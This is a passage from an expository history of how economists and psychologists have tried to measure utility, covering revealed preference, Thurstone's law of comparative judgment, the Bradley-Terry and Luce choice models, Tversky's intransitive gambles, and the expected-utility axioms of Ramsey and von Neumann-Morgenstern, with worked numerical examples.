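if *p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁*, then *p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂*.

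Consider a second shopper, who buys combination A in one week and B in the next.

| Week | Price of a loaf | Price of a bottle | Cost of A (4 loaves, 4 bottles) | Cost of B (8 loaves, 1 bottle) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 10 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 17 | B |

In the first week she bought A for 12 francs, although B would have cost only 10. In the second she bought B for 17 francs, although A would still have cost 12. The first purchase suggests that she prefers A to B and the second that she prefers B to A, so together they break the condition. If she had instead bought three loaves and six bottles for 12 francs in the second week, there would be no conflict, because that combination would have cost 15 francs in the first week, more than she spent then.

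A purchase record that breaks the condition doesn't prove that she is irrational. She may have had guests in the second week who wanted bread. The test assumes that her tastes stayed the same, and the record doesn't show whether they did. The condition also compares only two purchases at a time. With three or more goods, every pair of purchases can pass while the preferences they imply still form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker therefore extended the condition to longer chains of purchases.

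### Whether people can rank differences

Pareto was not quite content with a mere ranking. He thought a man could know roughly whether he gains more in moving from one combination of goods to a second than from the second to a third. He may know that his third glass of wine gives him less pleasure than his second, but he can't say exactly how much he would have to drink after the second glass to get the same pleasure as it gave him. If he could, Pareto wrote, pleasure would be a quantity. Passages like this fed a long dispute, which McLure (2005) describes, over whether Pareto was an inconsistent ordinalist, a believer in measurable utility, or simply confused.

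In 1934 the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that Pareto could not assume people can rank the differences between options and still hold that utility gives only an order. If people can rank the differences as well as the options themselves, utility has an interval scale. Suppose a drinker can find an amount of wine such that going from none to that amount improves her evening exactly as much as going from that amount to a full bottle. That amount lies halfway up the scale. She can then split each half in the same way, and continue until she has placed every amount.

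This requires options that vary continuously. Suppose she compares only tea, coffee and water, and says that the step from coffee to tea is larger than the step from water to coffee. The scores 100, 2, 1 and 4, 2, 1 both fit her answer but are not equivalent on an interval scale. Basu's *Determinateness of the Utility Function* (1982) shows that Lange's conclusion does not hold in general, but does hold when utility is continuous and the options form a connected range, as amounts of wine do. Samuelson had also replied to Lange in 1938 that her judgments would have to be consistent with one another. For example, if two steps are each as large as two others, the combined steps must be equal too.

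The mathematics doesn't establish whether people can make these judgments reliably. The shopper's purchases show that she prefers six loaves and three bottles to four of each, but not whether that improvement is larger than another. To find out, an economist would have to ask her, but Samuelson wanted to use only what she bought.

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch still tried to derive an interval scale from purchases. In *Sur un problème d'économie pure* (1926), where he called for a new discipline of "econometrics", he set out to realise what he called Jevons's dream of measuring marginal utility. He applied his method to sugar sales at a Paris cooperative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a household buys five kilograms of sugar a month when its income is 100 francs and sugar costs 2 francs a kilogram. Later it buys the same amount when its income is 200 francs and sugar costs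 3 francs, with other prices unchanged. If the marginal utility of sugar depends only on the amount of sugar, it is the same both times. The household buys sugar until another franc's worth adds as much utility as a franc spent on anything else. So 2 francs at the lower income add as much utility as 3 at the higher, which means the marginal utility of money has fallen by a third.

Fisher returned to measurement with a similar idea in *A Statistical Method for Measuring "Marginal Utility"* (1927), which assumed that families with equivalent food rations want one more unit of food equally strongly. He hoped to test whether a progressive income tax was just. Robbins criticised both men for relying on assumptions that were only conventional. Fisher had admitted some philosophic doubt but argued that "the problems of life cannot and do not wait".

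Frisch used sugar in the same way that Fisher used oil in his thesis. He assumed that the marginal utility of sugar depends only on the quantity of sugar, and this assumption selects one set of utility numbers from the many that fit the same purchases. Fisher also had to assume that different families feel the same want, which Robbins said nobody could test.

### Sen's objection to revealed preference

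In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices do not always show what a person prefers. One of his examples was the prisoners' dilemma. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both confess, each serves ten. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves twenty. If each cares only about his own sentence, each does better to confess, whatever the other does. But if both follow a code of never betraying a partner, both stay silent and serve two years instead of ten. An observer who inferred their preferences from their silence would wrongly conclude that each preferred two years in prison to going free at his partner's expense.

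Sen also asked why anyone should expect purchases to satisfy Samuelson's condition. Few people had tested it, and he thought economists believed it because it seems reasonable for someone acting on a stable preference. If so, Samuelson had not got rid of preferences, because the case for his condition depended on them.

Defenders of revealed preference reply that economists need to observe only choices. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economists use "preference" as a technical term for a consistent pattern of choice, so psychological evidence can neither support nor refute the theory. If the prisoners regularly stay silent, an economist can describe them as preferring silence and predict what they will do next time, whether the reason is loyalty or affection.

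This answers Sen if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it helps little in judging what would be good for the prisoners. If one of them stays silent out of duty and serves twenty years because his partner confessed, his choice alone doesn't show that he got what he wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists largely did not follow Samuelson's radical proposal, and that most now seem to treat preferences as mental rankings.

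## Scores from paired comparisons: Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce (1927–1974)

Samuelson required a shopper's purchases to be consistent, but people often choose differently when they face the same choice again. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart items are. He placed two items far apart on a scale if judges nearly always rated one above the other, and close together if the judges were almost evenly divided. Later researchers reached similar formulas from other starting points, and AI developers now use one of these, the Bradley-Terry formula, to train reward models.

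### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Someone who repeatedly compares the same two samples of handwriting will not always prefer the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone explained this by supposing that each sample makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next. The most common impression marks the sample's position on the scale. He called the standard deviation of the impressions the sample's discriminal dispersion, which is large for a sample that is hard to judge.

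The observer chooses whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If sample A is far above sample B, B will hardly ever seem better. If they are close, the impressions they make overlap and she will often choose B. So once we know how much the impressions vary, we can use the proportion of times she chooses A to work out how far apart the samples are.

Thurstone took the impressions of each item to follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between two such impressions is then also normal. If *S* stands for an item's position, *σ* for its dispersion and *r* for the correlation between the two impressions, his law is

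*S_A − S_B = x_AB · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B)*.

Here *x_AB* is the proportion of judgments in favour of A, converted into standard deviations of the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.67 for 75% and about 1.28 for 90%.

Nobody can solve these equations if every pair has its own correlation, because each new pair then adds an unknown as well as an equation. Even with the same correlation throughout, it takes at least five items, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the impressions of different items are uncorrelated and all have the same dispersion, which serves as the unit. The law becomes

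*S_A − S_B = √2 · x_AB*.

A is 0.95 units above B if the observer chooses A 75% of the time, and 1.81 units above B if she chooses A 90% of the time. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse work.

Thurstone denied that the bell curve was an assumption when a single observer makes all the judgments. The scale was an artificial construct, he argued, so he could space it to make the impressions normally distributed. A spacing that works for the impressions of one item may not work for those of the next, and Thurstone recognised that this made his definition testable. He had no proof that the bell curve would pass the test better than any other shape, but his scale values agreed closely with the data.

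The assumption of equal dispersions matters more. Fechner had treated equally noticeable steps as equal in size, and Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that this can be wrong when dispersions differ. Suppose impressions of handwriting sample B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. Let B lie one of A's standard deviations above A, and C one of B's standard deviations above B. Judges will then prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, although the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Thurstone thought the dispersions were probably equal for metal weights that look alike, but unlikely to be equal for school essays.

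### The seriousness of crimes

Weights can also be measured with a balance, but no instrument measures how serious people think a crime is. Thurstone tried to measure this with the same method in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He paired each of 19 offences, including vagrancy, libel, forgery, kidnapping and homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. He gave the list to 266 students at the University of Chicago, with short definitions because some students in a trial run had not known the terms. He asked them to underline the more serious offence in every pair and to guess if the two seemed equal.

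Thurstone imagined that 90% of judges think crime A worse than crime B, and 55% think B worse than crime C. He argued that, by common sense, A and B should then be much further apart than B and C. Under Case V the gaps are 1.81 and 0.18, so the first is about ten times the second.

In the actual data, 75.4% of the students thought forgery worse than bootlegging. Thurstone converted all the proportions in this way, computed a position for each offence, and set the zero at vagrancy, the least serious. All four sex offences ranked above every property offence. When students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% thought homicide worse, but rape ranked highest on the scale because of how the two compared with the other offences. Thurstone thought this discrepancy might only mean that the data were unreliable.

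He then estimated a separate dispersion for each offence and checked how well the numbers reproduced the votes. Seduction had a score of 2.273 with a dispersion of 0.438, and forgery had a score of 1.562 with a dispersion of 0.613. The gap of 0.711 is 0.94 standard deviations of the difference, which predicts that about 83% of the students would think seduction worse, and 82% did. Some predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9. The check used the same votes as the calculation, but the close fit was not guaranteed, because he was fitting 171 proportions with fewer than 40 numbers.

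This success leaves open what the scale measures. The law describes one person who judges each pair many times, but each student judged each pair only once. The 75.4% is therefore the share of students who thought forgery worse, and all of them may have been sure. Thurstone called this a weak point in his argument. He had to assume that opinions about each offence cluster around an average for the group, and elsewhere he warned that this assumption would fail if prejudices split the group. If half the students had thought bootlegging a grave crime and half had thought it harmless, the scale would have put it in the middle, even though no student thought it belonged there.

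### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that also gives each item a score *s*, but uses a simpler formula:

*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))*.

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item wins 73% of the time if its score is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable areas of application.

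The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same model in 1929, for chess. He gave each player a positive playing strength *γ* and took the chance that A beats B to be A's share of their combined strength:

*P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)*.

A player with three times her opponent's strength should win three games in four. If *s* is the logarithm of *γ*, this formula becomes the previous one. According to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026), Zermelo applied his method to the New York tournament of 1924. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) applies the method to elections and counts a tie as half a win for each side. It also describes the later versions of the model as rediscoveries.

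Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Both models predict how often A will beat C. A 75% win rate is odds of 3 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding score differences multiplies the odds, so A's odds against C are 9 to 1, or 90%. In Thurstone's Case V, a 75% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.674 standard deviations. The two differences add up to 1.349, which corresponds to a win rate of 91%.

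| A beats B | Score difference, Bradley–Terry | Score difference, Thurstone's Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

The two scales have different units, so only the relative sizes of the gaps are comparable. As the win rate rises from 75% to 99%, the Bradley–Terry gap grows by a factor of about 4.2 and Thurstone's by about 3.4, so the spacing of items that almost always win depends on the chosen curve. It is rarely possible to tell from data which curve is right. A proportion near 90% among 266 judges has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 90% from 91%.

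### Fitting the scores

Real results rarely fit any set of scores exactly. Suppose a judge compares each pair 20 times, choosing A over B 15 times and B over C 15 times. We would then expect her to choose A over C 18 times, but she does so 16 times.

The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed results as probable as possible. For any scores, the model gives a probability to each of the 60 choices, and we look for the scores that maximize the product of these probabilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. At the maximum, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 31 of its 40 comparisons, B won 20 and C won 9. Scores of 0.86 for A, 0 for B and −0.86 for C reproduce these totals. The fit is a compromise between the pairs, implying that A beats B 70% of the time instead of the observed 75%, and that A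 beats C 85% of the time instead of 80%.

Zermelo also found a procedure for computing the scores. Start with any positive strengths, and replace each by

*new γ_A = (wins of A) / Σ n_AB / (γ_A + γ_B)*,

where the sum in the denominator runs over A's opponents and *n_AB* is the number of comparisons between A and B. If all three strengths start at 1, the first round gives 31/20 = 1.55 for A, 20/20 = 1 for B and 9/20 = 0.45 for C. The second round gives 1.74, 0.92 and 0.38. A's strength is now 1.88 times B's, and with further rounds the ratio approaches 2.36, whose logarithm is 0.86.

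*On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) reports Zermelo's proof that, when every pair has met, these rounds raise the likelihood and lead to the unique best scores. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) points out that the rounds can take a long time. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives a procedure that reaches the same scores and was faster on every data set tried, often by a wide margin.

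Sometimes the comparisons don't determine a best set of scores. If A had won all 40 of its comparisons, raising its score would always make the results more probable, so no finite score would be best. If no item in one group has been compared with any item in another, the data can't show how to place the groups relative to each other.

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to every score in the example gives 10.86, 10 and 9.14, which predict the same choices. To set the zero point, people make the scores add up to zero or give one item a score of zero, as Thurstone did with vagrancy. A score of 0 or below therefore doesn't mean that an item is worthless or bad. The choice of curve does fix the unit, so doubling the scores to 1.72, 0 and −1.72 would raise the predicted share for A over B from 70% to 85%.

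### Luce's choice axiom and the two buses

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an assumption about choices among any number of options. Under his choice axiom, the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. If a diner picks soup three times as often as salad when those are the only starters, she must still do so when the menu also has melon. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

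The formula follows in two steps. Let *v* be the probability that she picks each starter from the full menu, and suppose none of these is zero. By the axiom, the ratio between any two options stays the same on every shorter menu. The probabilities on each menu must also add up to one, so

*P(x chosen from a menu) = v_x / (sum of v over everything on the menu)*.

With two options this is Zermelo's formula. The general formula also gives the probability of a complete ranking, if we imagine someone choosing the best item first, then the best of those that remain, and so on. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) describes this method. If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 9/13 × 3/4, or about 52%.

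A traveller choosing how to get to work can violate the axiom. Suppose he drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time, and the bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. He doesn't care about colour, so he should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. That would change the odds of car against blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, but the axiom requires them to stay the same. The formula therefore gives each option a probability of one third, which implies that he drives less once the red bus is added.

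Paired comparisons would not reveal this problem. When he is offered any two of the car, the blue bus and the red bus, he chooses each half the time, so three equal scores fit the results perfectly. The mistake appears only when someone uses the scores to predict a choice among all three.

### McFadden's utility plus noise

In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula from a model closer to Thurstone's. Each option has a fixed utility *s* plus random noise *ε*, which is drawn anew on each occasion, and the person chooses the option with the larger total. Economists call this a random utility model. If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve of equal spread for each option, the model is Thurstone's Case V. McFadden used a slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance that the noise is below any number *t* is exp(−e^(−t)).

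To find how often A beats B, first suppose that A's noise is *t*. Then A wins if B's noise is below *t + s_A − s_B*, which has a probability of exp(−e^(−(t + s_A − s_B))). Averaging over all values of *t*, and writing *z* for e^(−t), gives

*P(A beats B) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) · e^(−z·exp(−(s_A − s_B))) dz = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))*.

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The same calculation with more options gives Luce's.

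The model goes wrong with the buses because its derivation treats the noise in each option as independent. On a day when the traveller feels like avoiding buses, he will avoid both colours. If the two buses share the same noise, adding the red one doesn't take any trips away from the car.

McFadden's model does not specify what causes the noise. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, published as lecture notes, lists three reasons why choices fail to fit a fixed utility: people make mistakes or are uncertain, their preferences may break the axioms, and different people want different things. The formula treats all three as random additions to utility. The cause of the noise determines whether *s* is what a person really wants, what she wants on average, or an average over many people.

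### From how often to how much

Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce, and McFadden all make the probability of choosing one item over another depend on the difference between their scores. The curve relating that difference to the probability varies, but they all infer the scores from how often judgments disagree and treat differences between scores as distances in value.

Choice frequencies supply information that ordinal utility lacks. Pareto and Samuelson assumed that a shopper chooses the same way every time, so her choices reveal only a ranking. If her choices vary, their frequencies can also show how far apart the items are. This method can't measure a perfectly consistent person, because she always chooses the item she ranks higher, which makes every gap infinite and leaves only the order.

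Researchers can test part of the method. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C about 90% of the time, and a result of 60% over many trials would show that the scores don't fit the choices. But a perfect fit would show only that the scores summarise how often people choose each item, not that people care twice as much about a gap of 2 points as about a gap of 1.

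A large gap in score can go with a weak preference. Nearly everybody would take £10 rather than £9.99, so the two sums are far apart in score, though no one cares much about a penny. Or suppose a woman is torn between a free holiday in Rome and one in Paris, and chooses each half the time. Offered Rome or Rome with an extra pound, she takes the pound 99% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model puts Rome with the pound 4.6 points above Rome. Since Rome and Paris have the same score, the model predicts that she will also choose Rome with the pound over Paris 99% of the time. But a pound would hardly affect her choice between the two cities.

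Thurstone's full law can describe her choices because it includes a correlation between the noise in the two options. Whatever makes Rome seem attractive today makes Rome with a pound seem just as attractive, so the noise cancels and even a tiny difference decides her choice. Case V and the Bradley–Terry model leave out this correlation, so in them a consistent choice implies a large difference in value, even when the options differ by only a pound.

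The scores also depend on how careful the judge is. Suppose a wine taster picks the better of two wines 90% of the time in the morning but 60% in the evening, when she is tired. The gap between the wines falls from 2.20 to 0.41, though she may like both as much as before. Error rates are a reasonable guide to distance when the items differ in one quality that is hard to perceive and the judge makes all the comparisons under the same conditions. Weights lifted in a laboratory come close to this. For crimes, holidays or written answers, researchers have to justify the assumption that the noise is the same for every pair.

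### Tversky's gambles

All these models also rule out circular preferences. Suppose A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time. In Case V and the Bradley–Terry model, A must then beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Thurstone's full law guarantees only that A beats C at least half the time. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to find people whose choices violate even this weaker condition.

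The psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles, each shown on a card. The card gave the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to see.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
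| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He expected some people to ignore the small difference in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e and choose the better chance. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. They then played one of their choices, picked at random, for money. Six of the eight violated the condition, always in the direction he expected, and by his test the violations were statistically significant for five.

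The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds for the four neighbouring pairs, which would predict 99.7% for a over e. The model also fails when fitted to all his choices. Each gamble won between 37 and 43 of its 80 comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are almost equal and predict nearly random choices, even though he had a strong preference in most pairs.

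In a second experiment, 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants, described by their rank on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the rankings might not be perfectly reliable. He then selected 15 students and designed new applicants based on the differences in ability that each had tended to ignore. These students' choices were circular in 30.7% of all sets of three applicants, against 19.9% expected under the best-fitting transitive model.

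None of the students in the second experiment had noticed that their choices were circular, and a few emphatically denied it. Tversky doubted that they were being irrational. Comparing options one feature at a time saves effort and usually gives a good answer, but he had designed the options so that this method would lead to circular choices. He had also selected the participants, so his results show that circular choices can occur, but not how common they are.

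### The dispute over intransitive choices

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong distribution for his significance test. With the correct distribution, only one participant's violation remained significant. Jay Myung and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2005, using a Bayesian method that compares how well several models account for the data.

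Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), raised a more basic objection. They imagined a student who offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places: an alumni centre, a library and a coffee shop. Two-thirds of the time she prefers the centre to the library, and she prefers the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the centre, just as often. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearer place. Her ranking is therefore transitive on any given day, and the cycle appears only when her choices from different days are combined.

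If a person's ranking may change but is always transitive, the choice proportions must still satisfy

*P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1*.

The adviser's proportions pass the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time would fail it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and found a significant violation in one of his eight participants. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices for each pair. Only one student violated the condition significantly, in two of the three sets. Two violations in 54 tests is about what chance would produce. In simulations, their test detected violations 77% of the time on average, so it could have missed some.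 They also accepted that a model in which people switch between intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

Others have continued to look for circles. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people make risky choices in the way Tversky's explanation requires. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which a circle is more natural. For example, suppose each of three lotteries has three equally likely prizes. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7. The first will pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. In their experiment, circles could be the most common pattern, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations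 based on random but transitive choice.

This dispute is about whether people are rational, but scores from paired comparisons can fail even if they are. The adviser is consistent on each day, but because every meeting place wins as often as it loses, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts even chances for every pair. Tversky's first participant also passes Regenwetter and colleagues' test, so his choices may have come from transitive rankings that changed over time. No one set of scores can represent those choices, because a score for each gamble leaves out whatever made his ranking change.

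## Utility from choices between gambles: Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern (1926–1954)

Choices between gambles can show how far apart two options are for someone who always makes the same choice between them, which paired comparisons can't do. Suppose a woman prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home. She can choose either the film for certain or a gamble that gives her the concert or an evening at home. The lowest chance of the concert at which she would take the gamble measures how much she values the film relative to the other two. Frank Ramsey worked out a method of this kind in 1926. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated the conditions under which it works, and their version became the standard one in economics.

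### Ramsey separates desire from belief

Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, wanted to measure how strongly people believe things. He described his method in *Truth and Probability*, an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death at 26. The traditional method was to offer someone bets and see what odds she would accept. Ramsey thought this was basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a richer person and some people like or dislike betting itself. Whether she accepts a bet also depends on both how likely she thinks she is to win and how much she wants the prize, and a single choice reveals neither.

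Ramsey assumed that people weight the value of each outcome by how strongly they believe it will happen, and choose the option with the largest total. The values did not have to be pleasures, since people also want other things. He knew that this psychology was not exactly true, and compared it to Newton's mechanics, which is still useful although physicists know it is false.

To separate desire from belief, Ramsey needed a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, which he called ethically neutral. "The coin will land heads" usually qualifies, but "My team will win" does not, because a supporter cares about the win itself.

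The next step is to check that she thinks heads and tails equally likely. Offer her the concert if the coin lands heads and an evening at home if it lands tails, or the same bet the other way round. Let *b* be her degree of belief in heads, and *c* and *h* the values of the concert and the evening at home. If she is indifferent between the two bets, then

*b·c + (1 − b)·h = b·h + (1 − b)·c*.

This rearranges to *(2b − 1)(c − h) = 0*. She prefers the concert, so *c* and *h* differ, and *b* must be one half. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows that we can establish this without knowing the size of *c* or *h*.

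The coin can now measure differences in value. Let *f* be the value of the film and *w* the value of a walk. Suppose she is indifferent between two bets: the concert on heads and home on tails, or the film on heads and the walk on tails. Then

*½c + ½h = ½f + ½w*, and so *c − f = w − h*.

If there are enough possible outcomes, Ramsey's method gives an interval scale from choices between bets. Lange later derived the same kind of scale from people's judgments that two differences in preference are equal, for example that a concert is as far above a film as a walk is above staying at home.

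Once he had the values, Ramsey could measure other beliefs. Let the evening at home have a value of 0, the film 0.7 and the concert 1. If she finds the film for certain exactly as good as a bet that gives her the concert if it rains tomorrow and an evening at home if it doesn't, she must believe to degree 0.7 that it will rain. (This assumes that she doesn't mind the rain itself.)

The method depends on finding at least one proposition that is ethically neutral for her. Elliott later proved a theorem that does not use this notion, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey changed his mind about what the method measured. He gave up his psychological reading of degrees of belief and treated them as a condition of consistency in the theory that people maximise expected utility.

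### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions

By the early 1940s economists had rebuilt their subject on rankings and seemed to have abandoned measurable utility for good. Quiggin (2002) remarks in *Expected utility* that the mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern revived it almost immediately. They were writing about games, in which players often choose between uncertain results, so they wanted numbers that could be averaged. They did not cite Ramsey, so his essay is an earlier example of the idea but not a documented source. They did cite Bernoulli, who had assumed both the rule of expected utility and a particular utility curve. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences and let those preferences determine the curve.

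In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to heat. People once knew only that one body felt warmer than another, and the theory of heat later gave them numbers for temperature. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that utility might develop in the same way. They thought economists who used indifference curves had already accepted the most doubtful assumption, that a person can compare any two options. Numerical utilities would follow from the small further assumption that she can also compare gambles.

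Textbooks now usually give four conditions. Let *L*, *M* and *N* be lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with one entry. *L ≽ M* means that *L* is at least as good as *M*, and *L ≻ M* means that *L* is better than *M*. *pL + (1 − p)N* is a lottery that gives *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise.

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, *L ≽ M* or *M ≽ L*. She can compare everything.
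2. Transitivity: if *L ≽ M* and *M ≽ N*, then *L ≽ N*.
3. Continuity: if *L ≻ M ≻ N*, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that *pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N*. A large enough chance of the best makes the gamble better than the middle option, and a small enough chance makes it worse.
4. Independence: for any *N* and any *p* above 0, *L ≽ M* exactly when *pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N*. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides in the same proportion doesn't change which is better.

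She must also care only about the final probabilities, so a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance at a prize is worth the same to her as a 25% chance at that prize.

The case for independence is that a person never receives both outcomes of a gamble. A customer may prefer wine to milk when she has a drink alone but prefer milk when she has cereal with it, because she consumes the two together. If a coin decides whether she gets cereal or a drink, her choice of drink matters only when she gets no cereal, so she might as well choose wine.

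None of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is called independence. Their symbols stood for utilities, not lotteries, so two equally good options had the same symbol, and they needed no separate axiom to allow swapping one for the other inside a gamble. Jacob Marschak and others soon published versions of the axioms that Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, calls more transparent and compelling.

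Von Neumann and Morgenstern had more doubts about completeness. They thought a theory without it was possible but would describe each option by several numbers instead of one. They did not develop such a theory.

### The standard gamble

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the four conditions exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof also shows how to find *u*, starting with the best and worst outcomes on offer, here the concert and the evening at home.

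First, a larger chance of the concert is always better than a smaller one. One lottery might give a 60% chance of the concert and another a 50% chance, with an evening at home otherwise. If each has a hundred tickets, we can arrange them so that both lotteries give the same result on 90. On the other ten, the first gives the concert and the second an evening at home. By independence, only those ten matter, so the 60% chance is better.

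Next, she chooses between the film for certain and a gamble that gives her the concert with probability *p* and an evening at home otherwise. She prefers the gamble when *p* is 1 and the film when *p* is 0. By continuity, there is a value of *p* in between at which she finds the two equally good, and by the first step there is only one. That value is the utility of the film. Economists call this comparison a standard gamble.

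Finally, take any lottery and replace each of its outcomes with the equivalent chance of the concert. Independence makes each replacement exactly as good as the original. The lottery has now become a single chance of the concert, equal to

*p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)*,

where *p₁* is the probability of outcome *x₁*, and so on. This is the lottery's expected utility. Since a larger chance of the concert is always better, she prefers the lottery with the larger sum.

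Suppose the film is as good to her as a 70% chance of the concert, and the walk as good as a 30% chance. One friend offers to toss a coin to decide between the film and the walk. Another offers a 45% chance of the concert, with an evening at home otherwise. The coin toss is as good to her as a 50% chance of the concert (½ × 70% + ½ × 30%), so she should accept the first offer.

| | *u* | 50*u* + 10 | *u*² |
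|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Film | 0.7 | 45 | 0.49 |
| Walk | 0.3 | 25 | 0.09 |
| Home | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Toss for film or walk | 0.5 | 35 | 0.29 |
| 45% chance of concert | 0.45 | 32.5 | 0.45 |

The second column uses a new zero and a new unit, and the toss still has the higher expected utility. The last column squares the utilities in the first. The four outcomes keep their order, but the toss now has a lower expected utility than the 45% chance, which contradicts her preferences.

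The zero and the unit are arbitrary because they depend only on which outcomes we choose as endpoints. Suppose we add a weekend in Rome to the list, and she values the concert as much as an even chance of Rome or an evening at home. If Rome scores 1, the concert scores 0.5, the film 0.35 and the walk 0.15. Each number has halved, but the gaps between them are in the same proportions as before. Adding an outcome worse than staying at home would move the zero, again without changing these proportions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different people.

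### What continuity forbids

Continuity rules out any outcome so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, would settle a choice. Suppose a woman prefers £10 to £9, and £9 to death. Continuity implies that she would accept some small enough chance of death to get £10 instead of £9. Someone who crosses a busy road to save a pound on a purchase makes much the same trade, though many people find the idea shocking at first.

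People who would refuse some trades at any odds are harder to dismiss. A believer who thinks that the slightest chance of salvation outweighs every worldly good violates continuity, and so does a reader who would not risk losing philosophy for any quantity of wine. Their preferences may still be complete, transitive and independent, but representing them would take two numbers for each option, with the second used only to break ties in the first. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called continuity plausible and did not discuss such cases.

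### Mosteller and Nogee's dice

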